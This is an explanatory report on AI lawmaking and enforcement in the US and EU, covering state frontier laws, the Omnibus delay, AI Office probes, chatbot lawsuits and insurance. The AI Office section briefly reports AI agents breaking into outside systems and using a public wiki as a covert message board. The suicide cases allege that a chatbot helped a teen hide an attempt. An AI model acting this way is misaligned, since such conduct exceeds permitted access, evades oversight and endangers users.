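California nearly enacted the first American law on frontier models in 2024. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, maintain the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued them over serious harm. The legislature passed the bill that August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that a law aimed at the most expensive models could miss smaller, equally dangerous ones and give the public a false sense of security.

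Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener wrote a milder bill, which Newsom signed as SB 53 exactly one year after the veto. It requires large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, generally within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025, after Governor Kathy Hochul had negotiated it down to something close to California's law. It sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois then restored the audit requirement that California had dropped. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026), but the audits do not start until 2028, four years after Wiener's first bill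 proposed them.

Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reports that governors in other states had also vetoed or derailed broad bills, including attempts to hold developers responsible for biased systems, and that legislators were returning with more targeted ones. Colorado did pass a broad law on AI discrimination in May 2024, but postponed its start from February to June 2026. According to *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an unsigned explainer from Addicting Info, Colorado later became the test case in the legal fight with the federal government.

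In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Opposition was weaker than the vote suggests, because several senators had been negotiating a shorter ban until the night before and gave up only when the deal collapsed. In October, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was still interested in a moratorium, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025).

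On 11 December 2025, President Trump acted without Congress, signing an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened states with the loss of federal broadband money. The White House argued, in a statement quoted by Maui Now, that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine innovation and American leadership in AI. The three frontier laws give this argument only modest support. They differ in deadlines and audits, but all require published safety frameworks and incident reports, so a company that meets the strictest version has mostly complied with the rest. The argument is stronger for small businesses that use AI in hiring or lending, because state rules vary more in those areas and fewer of the companies have compliance departments.

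Congress can override a state law and a court can strike one down, but an executive order cannot repeal one. The privacy group EPIC has contested each federal attempt to override state AI laws since the order on these grounds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026 six senators introduced a bill to repeal the order (Sen. Brian Schatz's office, *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Repeal Trump's AI Moratorium*). States mostly kept passing laws, including Illinois, which passed its law seven months after Trump warned them to stop.

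Nearly every attempt at a federal AI law has also raised the question of whether to override state laws. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A Senate draft in September would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would also have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The same dispute has held up a federal privacy law for years.

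### One objection in the Senate

By mid-September 2026, the technology industry itself was warning of AI's dangers and asking for rules (ABC News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). Congress was about to leave for the midterm elections, and its window to act before them was "essentially shut" (Everett and Gold, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026). President Trump still opposed regulation (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety stalled at the end of the month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

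On 29 September Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his AI bill immediately, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He told his colleagues that the bill had been "as pared down as possible." It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Frontier developers would have had to give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

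Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects, as Belmore (2026) explains in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Cruz objected, saying that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He said he would prefer a role for "independent judges" and that federal standards also had to deal with the patchwork of state laws. He added that Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner", and that he was working with senators from both parties on a bill about catastrophic risks.

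There was no vote, so the episode shows little about how many senators would have supported mandatory reviews. Cruz had a point about haste, since the bill did not yet have a number. But two senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, had proposed the idea exactly a year earlier, in a bill that would have made developers submit information on advanced systems to the Energy Department before deploying them (Sen. Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). Hawley argued for mandatory testing again in a newspaper article on the day Cruz objected.

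On the same day, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and House Speaker Mike Johnson promised to "continue to assess and further deliberate". Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, told reporters that the Senate should come back early if AI caused a "catastrophic event" before the election. Steamboat and drug laws had also passed only after disasters.

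No comprehensive federal statute had passed by early December, though several bills were pending. Democrats will have majorities in both houses from January 2027, and three House members from both parties are launching a caucus on AI safety, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman, told the public not to expect much, saying Congress will never "bite the hand that feeds it". Trump can also veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house.

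### How long do major laws usually take?

Nineteen months or even four years is very fast compared with the 36 years between the first deadly steamboat explosion and an effective American boiler law. But the comparison makes AI lawmaking look faster than it should, because the AI figures count only the time until a rule existed or applied, not the time until it worked, as the boiler figure does.

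Recent technology laws are a better comparison. The EU took 51 months to move the GDPR from proposal to publication, 39 for the AI Act and 22 for the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. South Korea's legislature debated rival AI bills for more than four years before merging 19 of them. The AI Act therefore took a fairly normal time for a contested European law. The dates don't support its critics' view that the EU was uniquely slow, or the idea that ChatGPT made it unusually fast.

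Congress has sometimes acted much faster. It passed the Atomic Energy Act within a year of the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounts about eight months after the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Senator Elissa Slotkin now wants a joint committee on AI modelled on the one Congress created for atomic energy in 1946. But the government owned the whole nuclear industry then, and there were no state nuclear laws to argue about.

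### What speed bought

American legislators have found it easiest to agree on rules that protect children or the victims of sexual images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law within a year of its introduction, and the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act in January 2026. That April, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a bill on children and chatbots (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children*, 2026). Another bill on the subject, the CHATBOT Act, also advanced to the Senate floor (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*). Senators Cruz and Schatz wrote the CHATBOT Act together, although they disagreed about the first bill.

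A narrow scope is not enough to get a bill passed. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* listed a bill against deceptive AI content about election candidates as "introduced", the same status as a sweeping AI civil rights bill. Election deepfakes are a small subject, but any rule about them helps one candidate and hurts another. Fake nudes are less divisive because few politicians expect to gain from defending them.

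Around New Year 2026, users of the chatbot Grok had it undress photographs of real women on a large scale. The EU's AI Act did not ban such tools, but legislators were already negotiating a bill to amend it, meant mainly to simplify the Act and delay parts of it. They added a ban on "nudification" apps, which took effect on 2 December 2026, less than a year after the scandal. As with the general-purpose chapter, they moved fast because they could add to a bill already under negotiation, and a separate proposal would very probably have taken longer.

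Japan passed a broad law quickly. Its government sent the AI Promotion Act to parliament in February 2025, and parliament passed it three months later. The Act covers AI in general, but it contains no penalties and mainly requires companies to cooperate with government policy. South Korea's law does include fines, but they are capped at 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year. Legislators can agree on a broad law more easily when companies face little or no penalty for breaking it.

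State laws on frontier models mostly require a few very large companies to publish and report information, and leave them free to build what they like. In September 2026, the laws' sponsors in California, New York and Illinois jointly called on AI companies to sign an independently verified agreement to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up (Capitol Releases, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, 2026). The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect.

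## Can regulators enforce AI laws once they are passed?

Few statutes take full effect on the day they pass. Companies need time to change their products, and regulators have to hire staff and write the details that legislators left open. The EU AI Act allowed six months for companies to stop the practices it bans, a year for makers of general-purpose models to prepare, and two to three years for companies with "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts CVs. Opponents can use this grace period to push to change the law, and legislators may extend it if regulators are not ready when it ends.

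### Six days before the deadline

The EU extended its grace period in July 2026 with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Sources differ on when the EU adopted the Omnibus. The European Parliament's timeline gives 29 May 2026, but the text that the European Parliament (2026) adopted is dated 16 June, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has a signature date of 8 July on EUR-Lex, the official database of EU law. The regulation came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. The delay therefore gave an extra 16 months to companies that had gambled on it and very little to those that had prepared on time.

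In the preamble, the European Union blamed delays in producing the technical standards that tell companies how to comply, and in setting up national authorities and arrangements for checking products. It said these delays had created "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected".

The Omnibus left the rest of the Act largely unchanged. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the changes, it rolled back nothing that already applied, so the existing bans and the chapter on general-purpose models stayed in force. The Omnibus also included the ban on nudification apps. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that new transparency rules began on 2 August 2026. Chatbots have to tell users that they are not human, and deepfakes need labels.

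The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later date does not reduce those demands. Digital-rights groups, by contrast, opposed the Omnibus because it would make job applicants and borrowers wait longer for protection.

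Whether the delay was sensible depends on how officials use the extra time. By October 2026, one of the missing standards had come out. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was asking for comments on a draft form that some users of high-risk systems will need for assessing effects on people's rights. This progress is slow enough that another postponement would not be surprising.

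### Bans without an enforcer

Each of the 27 EU member states had to name two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. A market surveillance authority investigates AI systems and can penalise companies, and a notifying authority approves the bodies that certify products. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, counted nine states that had named both by 17 June 2026, ten months after the deadline. Twelve, including France and Germany, had partly completed the process, often with a bill still in parliament. Six had named neither. Spain had set up a dedicated AI agency in 2023 but was counted among the twelve because its notifying authority existed only in a draft law.

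Other counts differ. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight of the 27 national contact points on the Commission's list in March. The law firm CMS writes in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that every state met its duty to notify the Commission. Both may be right if some governments named existing product regulators before giving them legal powers over AI. The EU could then have 2,000 authorities but still too few with those powers.

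National authorities share responsibility for the bans and transparency rules, so a country without one has rules in force that no local body can enforce. The European Commission warns in *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* that it can take a government to court for missing the deadline, but those cases often take years. Meanwhile, late governments benefited from the Omnibus, because their failure to set up authorities became a reason to postpone the rules those authorities would enforce.

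### Colorado's law never took effect

Colorado postponed similar rules and then dropped them. Its AI Act of May 2024 required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important matters. It also required users to assess each system's impact every year. Governor Jared Polis said he had reservations when he signed the Act, and he asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

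They could not agree on how, so at a special session in August 2025 they moved the start to 30 June 2026 instead. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the Act, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The next month the legislature replaced the Act with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments. It mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable result and give them a way to have a person review it.

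For two years, Colorado therefore kept pace only in the sense that a rule existed, because the rule did not apply. Ordinary discrimination law covered employers and lenders throughout, so people had some protection. The replacement may be easier to enforce, because an investigator can more easily check whether a company sent a notice than whether it took reasonable care.

### The AI Office's first four months

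The Omnibus did not delay the rules on general-purpose models, which the Commission enforces itself through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand information, test models, order developers to reduce risks and impose fines. It can also fine a developer for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

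In its published guidance, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. It began using those powers three weeks after it got them. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. According to Cornelißen, more than 30 companies received them, most of which had not been talking to the AI Office informally.

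The harder cases concern AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions on a computer with little supervision. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude had also entered outside systems during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. According to Uuk, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. In early December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The AI Office has not announced a fine or an order against any developer.

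Four months is not slow for this kind of work. The EU's Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened its first case, against X, that December and issued the first fine in that case two years later. A similar timetable would put a decision on the 2026 incidents at the end of 2028, when the models involved would be several generations old. The Commission seems to expect long cases. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedures that would let six kinds of investigative step restart the five-year time limit on fines, up to a maximum of ten years.

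The Commission may also find that the AI Act doesn't cover these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, and some lawyers say this exemption applies to the break-ins. Stanciuc reports the opposing argument, that a developer whose test escapes has failed to assess its risks properly. The exemption made sense when legislators expected harm to begin with a product's release. If it covers these cases, the Act will do little about some of the best-known AI accidents so far.

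Outsiders find it difficult to judge whether companies have met even the simpler duties, such as reporting serious incidents "without undue delay". On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that it had an incident report. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks, but the Commission would not say when the report had arrived.

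### Forty people for thirty companies

The European Commission's AI Office has about 140 staff, 40 of whom work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about one person for each of the more than 30 developers it has to supervise.

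The FDA is a useful comparison because it also evaluates complex products made by others. Before layoffs in 2025, it had more than 18,000 staff and an annual budget of about $7 billion, nearly half of it from company fees. Its drug centre had more than 5,000 staff and approved 50 new drugs in 2024, or about 100 staff for each approval, though they also monitor older medicines and generics.

The two governments with the best-known AI testing bodies spend much less on them. Britain's AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In 2024 the US Congress allowed up to $10 million, about a seven-hundredth of the FDA's budget, for the AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of today's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Neither body is a regulator. They test models by agreement with the developers and cannot block a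 release, so the British institute has less power than the AI Office even if it is better equipped.

There are far fewer frontier AI developers than drug companies, so regulating them may not require an agency the size of the FDA. The AI Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists, and the EU's cybersecurity agency has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030, four times the present safety staff of 40. Pour Demain campaigns for strict enforcement, but it has a good reason for wanting more staff. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, it and other groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The present staff can read those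 declarations but probably cannot repeat many of the tests behind them.

### Who the American testers answer to

CAISSI's management is unsettled, which is a more basic problem than money. In spring 2026 the Commerce secretary invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, which is part of the Commerce Department. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI staff to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. A White House official mentioned coordination problems. By November CAISSI officials were informally reporting to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries the same Associated Press story, calls the centre "tiny" and says it has no permanent leader and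 has stopped publishing its research.

Closer ties to the White House could help if test results reach people who can act on them. The British institute is also part of a government department, but it publishes many of its findings, so other researchers can notice if it exaggerates a danger or plays one down. CAISSI's results now go mainly to an administration that opposes binding rules and that restricted and then released one company's models within a month. If politics affected a test result in either direction, the public would have little chance of finding out.

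### Measuring the wrong computing power

Even a regulator with enough staff can end up enforcing an outdated rule. The EU's threshold for "systemic risk", for example, is 10^25 operations in training. When legislators settled on that figure in 2023, the main way to make a model more capable was to train it for longer on more data. Since late 2024, developers have also improved results by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. The threshold does not count that computation because it takes place after training.

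Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the threshold, and that letting it work 100 times as long on each question improves its answers as much as using ten times as many operations in training. With that extra time, it would perform on hard problems like a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the threshold, yet the law would presume it to be an ordinary model. In 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI found trade-offs of roughly this size for several techniques, though they vary a lot between tasks. The extra computing costs money with every answer, which matters to a company offering a free chatbot but much less to a hacker with one valuable target.

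Training compute can be a misleading measure of a model's capability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model. Both very probably exceeded the EU's threshold, but a law with a threshold between the two would have put the stricter duties on the weaker model.

Defenders of the threshold can answer that it was only a first filter. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, and its guidelines count some of the computing that developers use to refine a model after its initial training. These powers help, but they require someone at the AI Office to notice the model and test it, which is the work that a simple threshold was supposed to avoid.

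### A law for products, and software that acts

AI agents pose the same problem that general-purpose models did when the EU was drafting the AI Act, because they too have no fixed use. The maker of software that ranks job applicants must document and test it before selling it. But a manager might ask an office agent to book a train on Monday and to shortlist 200 job applicants on Tuesday.

Under the Act, anyone who changes a general system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider. Once those duties apply in December 2027, a small firm could have to produce the same paperwork as a software manufacturer because it typed one instruction to an agent. The agent's developer can forbid such uses in its terms, but that leaves the responsibility with the firm, which knows least about how the agent works.

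The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, argued in 2025 that the Act still covers agents, since they run on general-purpose models whose makers must assess systemic risks. The Commission agrees that its rules for those models apply when the models are used in agents. These rules work best for dangers that a developer can find in the model itself. But an agent's behaviour also depends on the tools and passwords it is given and the other agents it interacts with, and a customer can add any of these long after the developer has finished testing.

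## Do courts and insurers act faster than legislatures?

A lawsuit avoids much of what slows a legislature. One injured person can start it without winning anyone's vote, and the law that person needs may already exist. A judge eventually has to rule on a motion, while legislators can leave a bill in committee for years. If the case survives its early stages, the plaintiff can demand the company's internal documents, a power that few AI regulators have. Insurers can also move quickly, because most business policies last a year and the insurer can change the terms at each renewal.

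Existing law can cover many harms from new technology. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son died by suicide, and the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* lists seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. A lawyer could have brought nearly the same claims against a carmaker decades ago.

### Five lawsuits, timed

| Case | Harm | Filed | First major ruling | Position in early December 2026 |
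|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (pirated books) | 2021–2022 | August 2024 | June 2025 | $1.5 billion settlement approved in July 2026, appeals filed |
| *New York Times v. OpenAI* (news articles) | By 2022 | December 2023 | March 2025 | No ruling yet on fair use |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (a suicide) | February 2024 | October 2024 | May 2025 | Settled and dismissed |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* (a suicide) | April 2025 | August 2025 | None known | OpenAI denies causing the death |
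| Public Citizen and others v. five AI companies | Mostly future | November 2026 | None | Just begun |

In the three cases that have had a major ruling, the first came seven to fifteen months after filing. That is faster than most statutes, but each ruling either decided only part of the dispute or let it continue.

In *Bartz*, three writers sued Anthropic for copying their books to train Claude. The company's main defence was fair use, an American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, depending largely on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. Judge William Alsup held that companies may train AI on books they have bought, but not build a library from pirated copies, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). He then let the three writers represent other copyright owners, whose claims eventually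 covered about 480,000 works. The law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work if the copying was deliberate, so Anthropic could have owed between about $360 million and $72 billion. It settled within weeks for about $3,000 a work. Final approval took another ten and a half months, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals.

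The *New York Times* case has been much slower. The judge let its main claims proceed after 15 months, and a dozen similar cases joined it in April 2025. The two sides then fought over evidence, including the newspaper's demand for 20 million private ChatGPT conversations (OpenAI, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*). They did not ask the judge to decide the central questions without a trial until September 2026. He is expected to rule within months on whether all or part of the case should go to trial in 2027, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). By then the lawsuit will have lasted about as long as the EU took to negotiate and publish its AI Act.

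### Companies changed their products first

The suicide cases had effects long before any judgment. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). Five weeks later it introduced parental controls, which let parents limit a teenager's use and can alert them to signs of serious distress. Parents and teenagers must link their accounts first, so the controls do little for families who don't know about the problem.

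Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had used Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. After Garcia and other parents sued, the company added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources. In October 2025, a year after Garcia's lawsuit, it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its bots. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*, attributes the ban to both lawsuits and regulatory pressure.

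California's legislature nevertheless produced a general rule before the courts did. Governor Newsom signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, in October 2025, three months before Garcia settled her case. The law requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people injured by a violation sue. Garcia had campaigned for the bill, so her case probably sped up its passage more than the dates alone suggest.

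### Who is bound by a ruling?

Judges have already disagreed about AI training. Two days after Alsup's decision, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal because AI-generated books could flood the market. Meta won because the authors who sued had offered too little evidence of this harm. A judge in Delaware had earlier rejected the fair use defence of Ross Intelligence, a start-up that trained a legal search tool on the publisher Thomson Reuters' summaries of cases. In 2023, the same judge had declined to decide the question without a trial, according to Jenner & Block.

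A trial judge's ruling does not bind judges in other cases, so the *New York Times* argues that the California decisions OpenAI cites should carry less weight than binding precedents from the Supreme Court and the appeals court for New York. The Supreme Court has not decided whether companies may train AI on copyrighted material they scrape from the web.

Appeals should eventually settle the matter, but slowly. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in May 2020, and the start-up closed the following January, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. The appeal did not reach oral argument until 11 June 2026. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Third Circuit Hears Oral Argument in Ross v. Reuters* (2026), calls it the first federal appeal to directly address AI training and fair use, and expects a decision in late 2026. The decision may not resolve the larger cases. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach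 Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, points out that Ross's tool did not generate text, used fairly uncreative summaries and competed directly with the publisher.

Settlements create no precedent. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes that the *Bartz* deal ended the case without the ruling that the rest of the industry dreads. Other companies did learn that pirating a book can cost far more than buying one. But investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in the month it settled, so it paid less than 1% of its value, while a smaller company might not have survived the same bill.

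### Proving that a chatbot caused a death

Parents who sue over a child's suicide have a harder case to prove than an author who can point to a pirated file, because they must persuade a court that a conversation caused the death of a child who may have had many other troubles. The Raines allege that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts and helped him hide an earlier attempt (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI replied in November 2025 that he had shown risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

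Both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline one day and make matters worse the next. American courts have traditionally held, with exceptions, that suicide is a person's own act and breaks the chain of causation. Even so, in May 2025 the judge in *Garcia* refused to dismiss most of the case, and in April 2026 another federal judge let a wrongful death suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths go ahead, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). These rulings only allow the plaintiffs to try to prove causation.

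Courts are even less suited to harms that are small for each person and spread across many. Hardly any child poisoned by leaded petrol could have shown which company's additive had lowered their IQ, or by how much. A job applicant who never hears back because of a faulty AI screening tool would have similar trouble, and might not know the employer used one.

### When the defendant runs out of money

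Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, agreed in January 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's. Google, which had rehired the company's founders, was also a party. The companies did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October.

Character.AI told the court that its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it short of cash. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), drawing partly on reporting by 404 Media, reports losses of $8–9 million a month in August. The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of the year, or about $7 million a month. The lawsuits added to its troubles, but it already had high costs and too little revenue.

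Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid first, and most people with injury claims share what remains with other unsecured creditors. If $30 million were left and those creditors were owed $300 million, each would receive ten cents on the dollar. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says it wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. A buyer could then keep running the chatbots without taking on the lawsuits over what they had done.

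At an auction in early December, an investment vehicle called Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's platform with a bid worth over $32 million, and Disney won a licence to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only $24.7 million of the larger bid was cash and that the court was due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December. Together, the bids are just above the low end of the company's own estimate of its assets, $50–100 million (CNN, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides*, 2026). Families whose settlements included Google are probably better placed than anyone whose claim is still open, because Google can pay.

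The bankruptcy court moved from petition to auction in about seven weeks, much faster than any of the injury cases. The speed worried state attorneys general, who asked the judge to keep sensitive data, and models trained on it, out of the sale. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the court should pause until it knows how the company built its models. He cites two cases in which the FTC made companies destroy algorithms built with improperly obtained data. The objection to a pause is that the company loses millions of dollars every month it keeps running, which leaves less for creditors, including injured users.

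### Asking a court to act in advance

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the AI business of SpaceX from developing or deploying new models. The nonprofits cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings of catastrophe (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). If they succeed, a court could prevent a disaster instead of compensating its victims afterwards.

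The nonprofits are relying on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In their complaint, they call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026). Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. In 2023 the state's supreme court accepted that an organisation can meet that test by showing it diverted resources to fight the practice, so the nonprofits may meet it.

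A harder problem is that California judges can decline such cases when they would have to decide complex economic policy. A freeze on frontier AI is close to a textbook example. A judge who ordered one would have to decide which models count as new and when development could restart, without the staff or public consultation a regulator would have. The executives' warnings make it hard for the companies to dismiss the danger as fanciful, but a warning about a future model does not show that the present business is illegal.

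### How insurers regulate

Liability insurance shifts some of the cost of being sued from a company to its insurer, which gives the insurer a financial interest in how careful the company is. Insurers can charge riskier customers more, refuse to cover some activities and require an inspection before they sell a policy, as boiler insurers did in the nineteenth century.

Suppose a company's customer-service chatbot has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million claim. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, and the insurer adds its expenses and profit to that. If an audit finds faults and fixing them halves the risk, the insurer can cut the premium by $50,000. A $20,000 audit would then pay for itself in the first year, so the company has a reason to get one even if no official orders it.

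Many insurers began by moving to exclude AI risks from their policies. Verisk, a company whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, released optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. One version removes coverage for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from a general business policy, while a narrower version removes only coverage for defamation and similar harms. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. Berkley's exclusion would have applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet.

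Because most business policies renew annually, insurers have had a chance to add the new wording to nearly all of them by December 2026. The wording's availability doesn't show how many insurers have added it. An exclusion may make a business hesitate to put a chatbot on its website, but it doesn't make the chatbot safer. The business must also pay any excluded claim itself, and if it can't, the victim gets nothing.

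The largest developers have also had trouble buying enough insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of coverage for AI risks, though another source told the paper the amount was much lower. Anthropic's book settlement alone was five times the $300 million figure.

Specialist insurers have started to fill part of the gap. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling policies backed by Lloyd's of London underwriters. Armilla tests a model before insuring it and can pay out if performance falls well below its initial level, for example from 95% correct answers to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched in San Francisco in July 2025, wrote a standard for AI agents that covers risks such as data leaks and harmful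 output. An independent auditor tests an agent against the standard, and AIUC decides whether to insure it, and at what price, partly on the result.

### Could insurers become AI's private regulators?

In *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025), AIUC's founders, Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang, argue that insurers, auditors and standards can reinforce one another and adapt faster than statutes. They have a commercial interest in this view, but there are precedents beyond boilers. American fire insurers helped finance Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical goods since the 1890s, and car insurers pay for crash tests.

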